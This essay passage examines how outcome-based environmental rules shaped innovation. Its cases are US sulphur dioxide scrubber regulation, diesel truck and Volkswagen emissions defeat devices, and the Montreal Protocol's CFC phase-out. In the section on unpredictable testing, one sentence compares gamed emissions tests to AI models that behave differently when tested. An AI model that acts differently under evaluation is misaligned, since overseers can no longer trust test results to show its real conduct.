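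London power stations had scrubbers as early as 1926, and Japanese plants installed the first large modern ones in the late 1960s, so American rules did not prompt the basic invention. But the early American scrubbers worked badly. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) reports that they corroded and filled with solid deposits, and that operators sometimes had to shut them down after a few days and clear them with shovels, jackhammers or dynamite. Engineers had not settled on a design either. According to a National Academies report from the mid-1970s, an expert panel considered 16 methods in 1970, but only six of them were discussed at an EPA review meeting in 1974, along with seven new ones.

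### The three rules

In 1971 the EPA limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu, about 75 percent below the average at the time. The limit was an outcome threshold, so a plant could meet it by installing a scrubber, washing some of the sulphur out of its coal or buying low-sulphur coal. *The Clean Air Act, the Electric Utilities, and the Coal Market* (Thomasian 1982), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, found that most utilities chose low-sulphur coal.

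Low-sulphur coal came largely from the West, and producers of high-sulphur coal in the Midwest feared for their sales. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to require a percentage reduction in emissions. The resulting 1979 rule kept the 1.2-pound ceiling and also required new plants to remove 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide, or 70 percent if that brought emissions below 0.6 pounds. Washing coal removed less than 30 percent, so although the EPA did not name scrubbers in the rule, in practice nearly every new plant had to install one, whatever coal it burnt.

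The 1990 law capped the industry's total emissions and required a permit for each ton emitted. The first phase began in 1995 with 263 of the dirtiest generating units, which received enough permits to emit 2.5 pounds per million Btu. The second phase began in 2000 and covered more than 2,000 units, with enough permits for 1.2 pounds. Plants could trade permits or save them for later. The law also repealed the requirement to remove a set percentage of sulphur, so scrubbers had to compete with other ways of complying.

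### One plant under each rule

According to Thomasian, a 500-megawatt plant with no controls would emit 91,980 tons of sulphur dioxide a year burning a high-sulphur coal and 7,665 tons burning a low-sulphur one. If the plant runs at 70 percent of capacity and uses 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, those totals equal 6 pounds and 0.5 pounds per million Btu. The table applies each rule to that plant, although the first two rules covered only new plants and the 1990 law also covered old ones.

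| Rule | On high-sulphur coal | On low-sulphur coal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Emits 91,980 tons | Emits 7,665 tons |
| 1971 limit | Must remove 80%; emits 18,396 tons | Need do nothing; emits 7,665 tons |
| 1979 percentage | Must remove 90%; emits 9,198 tons | Must remove 70%; emits 2,300 tons |
| 1990 cap, first phase (38,325 free permits) | Must cut emissions or buy 53,655 permits | Can sell 30,660 permits |

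The 1979 percentage rule allowed a new plant to emit 9,198 tons of sulphur dioxide from high-sulphur coal with a scrubber, but not 7,665 tons from low-sulphur coal without one. Thomasian projected that, compared with a return to the 1971 limit, the rule would cost $2,411 per ton of sulphur dioxide removed. Letting old and new plants trade emissions could achieve the same national total for $550 a ton.

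Under the cap, the operator would compare the price of permits with the cost of each method. Forecasters had expected permits to sell for $250 to $350 in the first phase, but the price fell to around $100. At that price, a scrubber that removed 90 percent of the high-sulphur coal's emissions would save $8.3 million a year in permits. The scrubber would have cost about $64 million to build at a new plant by the early 1990s, and more at an old one, before running costs. Switching to lower-sulphur coal would save slightly more in permits and require only changes to the boiler and fuel-handling equipment.

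### What the inventors did

Taylor and colleagues asked the patent examiner responsible for the field where to search, and found 2,681 American patents on sulphur dioxide control issued between 1887 and 1997. Before 1970, inventors filed no more than four a year, though the federal government had paid for research since 1955. After 1970, they filed at least 76 a year. The busiest years were 1978 and 1979, around the time of the percentage rule, and 1988 and 1992, two years before and after the 1990 law.

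Experts told Taylor and colleagues that the 1988 peak, which followed no new law, came from bills in Congress that seemed likely to require cheap scrubbers at every plant, old or new. Those bills failed, and the 1990 law made switching to lower-sulphur coal more attractive than the dry scrubbers that many inventors had been working on. Much as the earlier calculation with q would suggest, the inventors had acted on a forecast of the rule, which turned out to be wrong.

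The 1979 rule in effect required new plants to use scrubbers, which also led to new kinds of scrubber and discouraged work on the alternatives. Patents on washing coal had grown quickly in the early 1970s, when a plant could meet the limit by burning washed coal, but they fell steeply once washing could no longer satisfy the rule for new plants. Work on dry scrubbers grew instead, because a plant burning low-sulphur coal had to remove only 70 percent of the sulphur, and a dry scrubber was the cheaper way to do it.

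Private firms held most of the patents. The number of American scrubber suppliers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s, and electricity customers ultimately paid for much of what they sold. But the government did more of the development than it had for the catalytic converter. Utilities were arguing in court that nobody had adequately demonstrated scrubbers, so the EPA set out to prove they worked. In 1972 it paid for three prototypes at the Shawnee plant of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Taylor and colleagues call that site key to the scrubbers now in use around the world.

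They nevertheless conclude that regulation did more for invention than public research money did. In their statistical tests, the timing of laws and expected laws accounted for 39 percent of the variation in the patent series, and for 64 percent in a narrower set of 1,237 patents. Public research spending accounted for only 4 percent. The result for laws is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose the years in which each law should have had its effect. Patent counts also miss much of what public laboratories produce. Grover (2012), in *The “advancedness” of knowledge in pollution-saving technological change*, quotes an EPA record of its scrubber programme that lists more than 15 years of pilot tests, over 100 reports and only 11 patents. It is safer to conclude that public research brought almost no scrubbers into American plants before the late 1960s, when there was no rule, but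 brought many when combined with one.

### Did scrubbers get cheaper?

In *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis* (2004), Rubin, Taylor and colleagues used a series of engineering studies to estimate what it would have cost in different years to remove 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide at a new 500-megawatt plant burning high-sulphur coal. They fitted a learning curve to the results and found that the cost of building a scrubber fell by 11 percent each time the total scrubber capacity installed worldwide doubled. At that rate, it takes about six doublings to halve the cost. The cost halved over roughly twenty years from 1976.

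Running costs fell too. Taylor and colleagues examined 88 American plants that had each used wet scrubbers for at least twelve years. Each time the total electricity generated with these scrubbers doubled, their operating and maintenance costs fell by 17 percent. Part of the improvement came from changes in staffing. In the late 1970s a mechanical engineer typically supervised boiler crews who also ran the scrubber, but by the 1980s many utilities had hired chemical engineers or trained specialist operators.

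Bellas (1998), in *Empirical evidence of advances in scrubber technology*, modelled the costs that American plants reported, allowing for differences in design and performance, and found no significant progress from older scrubbers to newer ones. The cost of running a given scrubber tended to fall as it aged. This second finding fits what Taylor and colleagues say about operators learning on the job, but the first does not fit what they and Rubin say about cheaper designs.

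The engineering studies hold the plant and the coal constant, but there are only a few of them, and they estimate costs for a model plant. The reported costs are actual costs, but they vary with the site, and utilities do not all count the same items. Bellas also used the passage of time to represent technical change, which would miss progress that came in bursts. The engineering studies are probably the better guide to whether the design improved, and the reported costs to whether a utility could expect to pay less. A better design can still cost more if the price of materials rises. Power Magazine's *What's That Scrubber Going to Cost?* reports that average scrubber costs rose 21 percent between its 2005 and 2007 surveys, and it attributes the risk of overruns to commodity prices.

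### Did trading lead to better scrubbers?

*Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001), a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2003, reports that the average number of patents granted fell from about 75 a year in 1972–78 to 71 in 1979–91 and 66 in 1992–97. These counts ran slightly against economists' prediction that permits would encourage more invention than direct controls. Popp then asked whether the patents had begun to serve a different purpose.

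The study linked patents to 180 scrubbers that American coal plants had installed by 1997. For each year, Popp calculated a stock of knowledge by adding up past patents. Each patent's weight in the total rose for about four years as the knowledge spread, then fell as newer patents overtook it. A second stock included only patents granted from 1990 onwards. Popp then tested how far each stock explained the share of sulphur dioxide that new scrubbers removed, after allowing for the rules each plant faced, the price of low-sulphur coal and other factors. He ran a similar test on the scrubbers' running costs.

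Patents from before 1990 cut the cost of running scrubbers but had almost no effect on how much sulphur they removed. Four years after its grant, an average patent lowered a scrubber's running costs by about $4,000 a year, out of an average of $3 million. Popp estimates that one such patent saved the industry about $6 million over the life of the scrubbers in the sample, against research costs of perhaps $1.5 million. Patents from the 1990s cut costs somewhat more and also improved removal. Those granted in a typical year together raised the share of sulphur removed by about 1.6 percentage points.

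In the worked example, an operator burning high-sulphur coal emits 4,599 fewer tons a year if it improves its scrubber from 90 to 95 percent removal. The operator earned nothing for that reduction under the 1979 rule, but with permits at $100 a ton, it was worth about $460,000 a year. Plants bought scrubbers that matched these incentives. Under the 1979 rule, 44 percent of the scrubbers in Popp's sample removed exactly 90 percent of the sulphur, and only 17 percent removed more. Of the 26 in the group covered by the 1990 law, 19 removed 95 percent or more.

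Taylor and colleagues agree with Popp that the patent peaks of the late 1970s came before trading, but they disagree about when scrubbers improved. By their account, the best wet scrubbers already removed 95 percent by 1989, engineers had largely solved the problem of breakdowns, and building costs had done most of their falling. If so, trading gave plants a reason to buy high-performing scrubbers that suppliers already knew how to build, which Schumpeter would class as diffusion rather than invention.

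Popp anticipated part of this objection and repeated the test on the assumption that a patent takes 17 years to reach its full influence. Even then, the older patents had almost no effect on removal. But the stock of post-1990 patents grew during the same few years in which plants began to profit from higher removal, and with only 26 scrubbers it is hard to separate the effect of new knowledge from that of new demand. Popp's table also includes 15 scrubbers outside the 1990 group that removed 95 percent or more. There is therefore stronger evidence that the permits changed what plants bought than that they changed what engineers could build.

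Later cost data suggest that trading deserves only limited credit for making scrubbers cheaper. Lange and Bellas (2005), in *Technological change for sulfur dioxide scrubbers under market-based regulation*, found that scrubbers installed under the 1990 law were cheaper to buy and run than older ones, but costs seemed to have dropped once rather than begun a steady decline. Competition with low-sulphur coal could explain the drop, since scrubber suppliers could no longer count on a captive market.

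Defenders of trading can reply that it came too late for a fair test, because the technology was already mature. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think the earlier rules did so well that trading would have to perform very well to match them in a future trial on a younger technology. Both sides also group the 1971 and 1979 rules together, Popp as "command and control" and Taylor and colleagues as traditional regulation, which obscures a difference between them. Average removal in Popp's data rose under the 1971 limit and levelled off only under the 1979 rule's fixed percentage, so the fault that Popp finds in direct regulation may belong mainly to the 1979 rule.

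### Compliance by substitution

An outcome threshold rewards the cheapest way of meeting it, which may not involve any new safety technique. Under both the 1971 limit and the 1990 cap, many operators bought different coal. Popp cites an estimate that switching fuel accounted for 55 percent of the reductions in 1995 and scrubbing for the other 45 percent.

Grover examined more than 16,000 declarations that operators made to the government between 1996 and 2005 about how a generating unit was complying. About 19 percent named low-sulphur fuel and fewer than 2 percent named a new scrubber. Operators seldom chose scrubbers, but this is consistent with the 1995 estimate, because one scrubber at a large plant can remove as much sulphur dioxide as many smaller changes elsewhere. An employee at one utility told Grover that its executives had used cheap coal and saved-up permits to put off buying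 scrubbers until the technology matured. Permits gave that company a reason to let others pay for developing the technology.

Switching to low-sulphur coal involved some innovation. Mining companies in Wyoming and Montana used bigger trucks and conveyors, railways laid extra track and ran trains of more than 100 wagons, and power plants learnt to burn coal that their boilers had not been built for. Little of this was technology for controlling pollution, and much of it would have happened anyway. The western coal boom had begun before 1990, and railway deregulation, under way by 1976, cut the cost of carrying coal east. Avoiding a ton of sulphur dioxide by changing coal did as much for air quality as removing a ton with a scrubber, and usually cost less. The distinction matters only if the aim was to produce a technique that others could use later.

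The history of limits on nitrogen oxides, which come from the same chimneys, suggests that stringency matters more than the form of the rule. Rubin and colleagues report that the 1971 American limit required only a modest cut, which plants could make with cheap changes to their burners. Japan set strict limits in the 1970s, and its industry pioneered a catalytic system that could remove 80 percent of these gases. American coal plants first installed that system in 1993, and large numbers did so only after the EPA required much deeper cuts.

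A stricter sulphur limit could have prevented plants from complying simply by switching to low-sulphur coal, without prescribing a percentage reduction. At 0.3 pounds per million Btu, the example plant would have had to remove 95 percent of its sulphur dioxide if it burnt high-sulphur coal and 40 percent if it burnt low-sulphur coal. Washing the coal could not have achieved either. The operator could still have chosen between wet and dry scrubbers, or built a plant that burnt natural gas. But in 1971 no one could have been confident of removing 95 percent, and the Midwestern coal industry would have fought such a limit even harder than the one adopted.

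## Diesel engines that passed the test and failed on the road

Limits on car exhaust apply to every mile a car drives, but regulators can't measure every mile, so they test a few vehicles in a laboratory and assume that the rest will do as well on the road. That assumption failed badly for diesel trucks in the 1990s and again for Volkswagen's diesel cars from 2009.

### How a limit becomes a test

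In an American emissions test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds and instruments analyse the exhaust. The main schedule lasts 31 minutes and covers 11 miles, with an average speed of 21 miles per hour and a maximum of 57. Its designers based it on a route through downtown Los Angeles. Thompson, Carder and colleagues later drove that route with instruments on board for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014).

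With a fixed schedule, every maker faces the same test, and engineers can check a design before they submit it. But the schedule leaves out much ordinary driving, such as long climbs. In 1996 the EPA added laboratory segments for conditions the original test had missed, including fast, aggressive driving and air conditioning on a hot day, but makers knew those schedules in advance too.

They can profit from that knowledge because cleaning diesel exhaust has running costs. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes the two main devices for controlling nitrogen oxides. Selective catalytic reduction sprays urea and water into the exhaust to break the gases down, so the car must carry a tank of the fluid. A trap stores the gases and needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clear it, which lowers mileage. A car that used less urea or fuel would please its buyer and could still pass if it cleaned its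 exhaust fully during the test.

### Truck engines in the 1990s

At the end of the 1980s the EPA set emissions limits for heavy diesel engines, and meeting them required technology nobody had yet developed, according to *New tech, old regs*, an article in the trade publication FleetOwner. Engine makers responded with electronic controls, which met the limits and also improved fuel economy. The limits therefore helped bring in a new technique, but an engine run by a computer could also behave one way in the test and another on the highway.

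In 1997 the EPA tested one company's diesel engine and discovered that it passed the official test but polluted more on the road. A year later seven makers, with 95 percent of the American market, settled charges of installing "defeat devices", software that turns down the pollution controls outside the test. According to the Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), the engines met the limit during the EPA's 20-minute test but emitted up to three times as much on the highway. The makers had sold about 1.3 million of these engines, whose excess emissions in 1998 alone came to more than 1.3 million tons, or about a ton per engine.

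The makers agreed to spend more than $1 billion, including $83.4 million in civil penalties. Most of the rest was for cleaner engines, recalls and further tests. They also had to meet the limits planned for 2004 about 15 months early, as Truckinginfo's *Engine Manufacturers to Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines* reports.

The engine makers contested the charge, and because they settled, no court decided it. The EPA had certified all the engines on a test that imitated stop-and-go city driving. Transport Topics' *Evidence Grows That EPA Knew About Diesel Engine Test Flaws* reported that Cummins backed Volvo's claim that an EPA official had heard about the makers' strategies at a 1994 meeting in Geneva. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that the engines had met precisely the EPA's standards on the EPA's own tests. If the makers were right, the EPA shares the blame.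 Either way, the agency could learn very little from a city-driving test about trucks that run mostly on highways.

Under the settlement, six of the makers also hired West Virginia University to review the available technology and propose a mobile system for testing a truck's exhaust on the road. EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From 2004 and Later Model Year* (2000) then introduced tests of truck engines over a much wider range of conditions, starting with the 2007 model year. EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) required makers to check trucks in use with portable instruments. Passenger cars were still tested only in the laboratory.

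### Volkswagen's cars

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits. They realised that they could not meet the limit on nitrogen oxides and also attract enough buyers, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. So they cheated with software that recognised the test's published driving schedules. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

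The study that exposed this was meant to find out whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving, not to find fraud. The ICCT (International Council on Clean Transportation), a non-profit research group, wanted to give European governments an answer, so it hired West Virginia University to test three cars that had passed the strict American test. The university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), puts the award at about $69,000. The researchers rented two of the cars, got the third from a private owner, and drove them on five routes in California with portable instruments. California's regulator also put the two Volkswagens through the official test.

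| Car and device | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory (limit 0.04 g/km) | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta, trap | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat, urea system | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5, urea system | No result reported | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly route |

Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars. Still, the BMW, the heaviest of the three, stayed within the emissions limit on most routes, so a technique that could largely control emissions on the road was already on sale.

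Volkswagen employees then gave regulators innocent-sounding technical explanations for more than 18 months. The EPA formally accused the company in September 2015 (*Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). By 2017 Volkswagen had agreed to spend up to $25 billion in the United States, including buybacks (Fortune, 2017), or about $42,000 per car. The truck makers had agreed to spend roughly $800 per engine in total, including $64 in civil penalties.

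The size of the penalty for cheating affects whether firms try to invent better techniques. The earlier calculation assumed that a firm without a new technique must leave the market, but a firm that can cheat on the test has another way to stay. Suppose again that staying is worth 1,000, that research costs 100 and succeeds one time in five, and that the government is certain to apply the limit. The expected gain from research is then 200 − 100 = 100. Cheating costs almost nothing, but a firm that is caught loses the market and pays a penalty of 3,000. If the chance of being caught is d, the expected gain from cheating is 1,000 − 4,000d. When d is 10 percent, this is 600, six times the gain from research. Research becomes the better choice only when d exceeds 22.5 percent. A stricter limit makes matters worse if it lowers the odds that research succeeds, because the expected gain from cheating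 stays the same.

### The case against performance standards

Coglianese and Jennifer Nash of Harvard studied the truck scandal in *The Law of the Test*. They think the truck scandal should have allowed the EPA to anticipate Volkswagen's. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, also by Coglianese and Nash, summarises the argument that a firm free to choose its own method will use that freedom to serve its own interests. Firms have a reason to get round any test the regulator devises, or to satisfy its letter in the way that suits them best, so the rule can only be as effective as the test. Coglianese and Nash cite an estimate that the trucks' excess emissions may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

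Firms can also meet a limit as written while defeating its purpose, without breaking the law. Coglianese's essay *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, calls this "teaching to the test" and distinguishes it from fraud. A test can also miss a danger. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) gives the example of early American airbags, which makers designed to pass a crash test with a dummy the size of an average man. The airbags protected many people, but a force suited to an average man killed a number of children and smaller adults.

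Coglianese and Nash recommend that regulators try to foresee how firms will respond to a test and keep looking for evasion. They do not call for abandoning performance standards, and the diesel cases would be a poor argument for doing so. An inspector enforcing an equipment rule would have found a trap or a urea tank in Volkswagen's cars, but the software would still have turned down the emission controls on the road. A process rule would have relied on documents from a company that misled regulators for a year and a half. Coglianese accepts that firms can game any kind of rule, though he thinks a sharply defined target may make gaming more likely. He urges governments to compare how they would enforce each kind of rule, and one advantage of a threshold is that an outsider with the right instruments can check the result.

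### What happened when Europe changed the test

The European Union cut its limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars in stages from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometre, according to its Joint Research Centre. TU Dresden (2025) measured the exhaust of passing cars with roadside instruments and found that emissions rose for a long time instead. Joint Research Centre scientists had reported in 2011 that diesels exceeded the limits by an average of four to seven times on certain road routes. Thompson and colleagues say this finding prompted the American study.

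After the scandal, government agencies across Europe began testing cars on the road. An ICCT white paper collected results for 541 diesels. Those built to the Euro 5 standard averaged 4.1 times their limit of 180 milligrams, and those built to the newer Euro 6 standard averaged 4.5 times their limit of 80. Average emissions therefore fell from about 740 milligrams to 360, and defenders of the limits can fairly say that exhaust treatment improved under them even though the test was poor. But the average Euro 6 car still emitted twice what the older standard allowed.

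The problem went well beyond Volkswagen. MIT News' *Emissions from most diesel cars in Europe greatly exceed laboratory testing levels* describes a study in which diesels from ten large makers emitted up to 16 times more on the road than in the test, apparently without breaking any EU law. The EU's top court later ruled more strictly on what counts as a defeat device. In light of those rulings, ICCT's *Reassessing NOx Emissions from Diesel Cars* (2023) found suspicious emissions in at least 77 percent of official tests of diesels certified before road testing began.

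Between 2017 and 2019 the EU made a road test with portable instruments compulsory for new cars but kept the limit at 80 milligrams. TU Dresden found that the new test finally brought diesel cars within that limit. *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon* (Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues, 2025) also found much less nitrogen oxide and soot from the newer cars. Some of the latest diesels emit so little that *Detected or not?* (Yang, Rushton and Tate, 2025) investigated whether roadside instruments can still measure their emissions reliably. But the ICCT reports that even diesels certified to the world's strictest standards sometimes emit two to four times the limit.

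Fear of another scandal may explain part of the improvement, because that fear arose at about the same time as the new test. Trucks help to separate the two effects, because European trucks had faced road tests since 2013. ICCT (2021) reports that the benefit was evident in the early days of those rules. The trade publication Just Auto describes a comparison in which 24 trucks and buses averaged about 210 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Diesel cars of the same generation, still certified only in the laboratory, emitted more than twice as much, according to ERTICO's *More NOx from modern diesel cars than trucks*. The sample was small and trucks have more room for equipment, but it is striking that vehicles many times heavier emitted less.

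The road test led to very little invention. It made companies refine the technology they already had and use it properly. Japanese industry had pioneered catalytic removal of nitrogen oxides for power plants in the 1970s, and BMW was selling a car with a version that mostly worked before Europe changed its test. The clearest new technique to come out of enforcement was the portable measuring system, and the truck makers paid for early work on it because a settlement required them to.

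### What a threshold needs besides a number

Someone other than the maker has to do the testing. The American programme of 2005 had truck makers run the road tests themselves. The university researchers who caught Volkswagen got their cars from rental agencies and a private owner, so the company had no chance to prepare them. EU member states must now carry out a minimum number of independent tests each year.

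The maker also should not be able to predict the test conditions. A European working group considered two options, a randomly generated laboratory schedule and a test on the road. Road conditions vary widely on their own. On one Los Angeles highway route, Thompson and colleagues averaged 78 kilometres per hour in light traffic and 42 in the evening rush. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced it would add screening for defeat devices to its programme. Unpredictable tests are harder to cheat, which also matters for AI models that behave differently when tested. But their results are harder to compare, so regulators usually add an allowance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* shows how quickly allowances add up. If a truck engine's limit is 20 milligrams per unit of work, a factor of 1.5 for road conditions and another 10 percent for instrument accuracy raise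 the level at which the EPA can act to 33.

Finally, someone has to keep checking trucks' emissions after the sale, because the equipment that controls them wears out. *Emission deterioration of modern trucks observed with remote emission sensing measurements* used several thousand roadside readings from Belgium and Switzerland and found that trucks' nitrogen oxide emissions rise as their exhaust treatment ages. American trucks have had a built-in check: if the treatment system fails or runs out of fluid, the engine loses power until someone fixes or refills the system. The EPA has been loosening that requirement. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack*, the agency first let trucks with a fault run for thousands of miles instead of a couple of hundred, and now proposes to end the power cuts. The proposal, published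 in July 2026, would also amend the limits for 2027 trucks. Eight environmental groups oppose it in NRDC's *Coalition Comments on EPA's Proposed Repeal of Heavy-Duty Truck Pollution Standards* (2026), arguing that it would deeply undermine the cuts in nitrogen oxides that the EPA adopted in 2023.

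## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

The rules on cars, trucks and power plants all allowed some pollution. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in 1987, went further and eventually ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that thin the ozone layer. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the treaty has halted 99 percent of world production of the chemicals it controls. The treaty is the best evidence that a prohibition can spur invention. But it at first only limited quantities, and an earlier American ban on CFCs in spray cans seems to have prompted very little research.

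### Why CFCs were hard to replace

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn or corrode metal, and they are not poisonous. General Motors' laboratories discovered them in the 1920s, and refrigerator makers adopted them in place of toxic or flammable coolants. Because they were also cheap, other manufacturers used them to propel sprays, blow foam and clean electronic circuits.

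CFCs are so stable that they survive the slow drift up to the stratosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that they break down there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

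A substitute had to behave like a CFC in the same machines but contain less chlorine. Chemists knew roughly which molecules to try. The common refrigerant CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does less harm to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. But a small change in the molecule can also make it flammable, toxic or unsuitable for existing equipment. The Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in 1988 that a promising replacement for an electronics solvent had proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

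*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) notes that patents on such compounds go back to the 1930s. Industry still had to learn how to make them cheaply in bulk, whether they were safe, and how to redesign the equipment that would use them.

### The aerosol ban of 1978

In March 1978 three US agencies banned CFCs as propellants in all but "essential" sprays, such as some medical inhalers. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for nonessential sprays that October, and spray makers had to stop using them in December. According to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), aerosols had made up more than half of American CFC use, and the ban cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95 percent.

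Companies could comply with the ban without inventing a new technique. CPSC, the consumer safety agency, which issued the ban with two other agencies, had noted in its proposal that most other aerosols already used different propellants. Companies could also sell pump sprays or roll-on deodorants. Many had switched before the deadline because customers were worried and Johnson Wax had publicly given up CFCs in 1975. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that emissions from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

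Dugoua finds few patents or articles on CFC substitutes in these years. The study covers chemicals meant for foams, refrigeration and solvents, so it could have missed some new propellants. The ban may also have kept a new propellant off the market. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that customers and regulators moved too fast for DuPont, the largest CFC producer, to commercialise a less harmful one. Meanwhile, other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by 1985 American consumption was above its pre-1974 level.

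### The research that stopped and started again

DuPont had begun looking for substitutes in the mid-1970s. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading replacement for CFC-12, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that the company spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s.

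In 1980 the EPA proposed restricting the other uses of CFCs. Industry resisted, and the Reagan administration, which opposed new regulation, took office in 1981. The National Academy of Sciences then lowered its forecast of ozone loss from more than 10 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont stopped funding the research around this time.

The environmental group Greenpeace alleges in *Du Pont* that the company stopped because it knew it would face no political pressure. DuPont said it stopped because customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs. Both explanations are probably right. Manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, so hardly anyone would buy them without a rule. In a September 1986 position statement, DuPont said that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives to commercialise the substitutes,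 and that with those incentives it could introduce them in volume in roughly five years.

By then regulation had become more likely. In 1985 British scientists had reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole, and governments were discussing limits. DuPont's scientists calculated in 1986 that continued growth in CFC production would deplete the ozone layer. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the company's environmental manager believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. DuPont endorsed an international limit and, by Falkner's account, revived its research that year, before the treaty existed. It committed more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

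The evidence therefore fits well with the account that research followed the prospect of regulation, although the science changed at the same time. The chance of an enforced limit, q in the earlier calculation, fell in the early 1980s and rose again in 1986.

DuPont also faced competition from rivals including Allied-Signal in the United States, ICI in Britain and Atochem in France. Thirteen producers shared safety testing but competed to manufacture the new chemicals. In 1988 the trade press expected no commercial HFC-134a before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start production by the end of 1990, several months ahead of ICI.

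### From a cut to a ban

Twenty-three countries, including the United States, signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* in September 1987. It limited the production and consumption of five CFCs and weighted each chemical by how much ozone it could destroy, so a country could use more of a less destructive CFC if it used less of a more destructive one. Later meetings in London and Copenhagen tightened the limits. The table gives the schedule for industrial countries.

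| Decision | Limit on the five CFCs, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | No increase from 1989; 20 percent less from July 1993; 50 percent less by 1998 |
| London, June 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75 percent less in 1994; complete phase-out by 1996, except for essential uses |

Congress and the EPA had repeatedly postponed the limits on car exhaust, but the CFC deadlines moved earlier, partly because of new measurements of ozone loss and partly because companies kept finding they could phase out the chemicals faster. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported losses over the Northern Hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The German producer Hoechst followed, and by April 1989 it was aiming to stop in 1995.

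Falkner therefore objects to describing the treaty simply as technology-forcing. Governments relied on companies to tell them what was feasible, so corporate research also shaped the rules. According to Dugoua, a modest but binding cut led firms to do research, which lowered the expected cost of the next cut and made a stricter agreement possible. This answers the economist Scott Barrett's argument that countries join such treaties in large numbers only when the required cuts are cheap enough that they would have made most of them anyway. The first cuts may have been fairly cheap, but in 1987 neither the producers nor their customers accepted that a complete phase-out was feasible.

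The United States used economic incentives as well as prohibition. From July 1989 it divided its quota into tradable allowances, and in 1990 it began to tax CFCs at a rate that rose each year. By January 1993 American production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals was more than 40 percent below the treaty's limit. Because American firms faced a cap, a permit market, a tax and an approaching ban at once, the national figures cannot show how much each contributed.

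### Counting patents and articles

To measure the treaty's effect on research, Dugoua listed 14 chemicals that experts had considered promising substitutes and found 3,270 American patents and 1,926 scientific articles that mentioned them by name. Because research might have grown after 1987 even without the treaty, Dugoua compared these chemicals with hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which industry uses for similar purposes but which have no connection with ozone. The main comparison used the 28 pollutants whose research trend before the treaty was closest to that of the substitutes.

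Between 1988 and 1992, the average substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400 percent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. Articles rose by more than 500 percent. The difference became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles.

These figures count a patent several times if it names several substitutes, as about 40 percent of the patents did. Dugoua therefore made a second estimate that treated the 14 substitutes as one chemical and compared it with a mix of pollutants weighted to match its earlier record. By that method, patents rose by about 135 percent and articles by 177 percent. The lower figures are probably safer, though still large.

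Dugoua finds that patents on substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was signed, although DuPont and Allied filed a few influential ones within weeks. This suggests that the companies had not already developed substitutes and kept them secret, as some accounts hold, because they would then have rushed to file patents before a rival did. As late as August 1988, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that no substitute matched CFCs for efficiency or durability. Patents also rose sharply for almost all of the substitutes used only in industrial processes that consumers never see, which is evidence against public alarm about the ozone hole as the cause.

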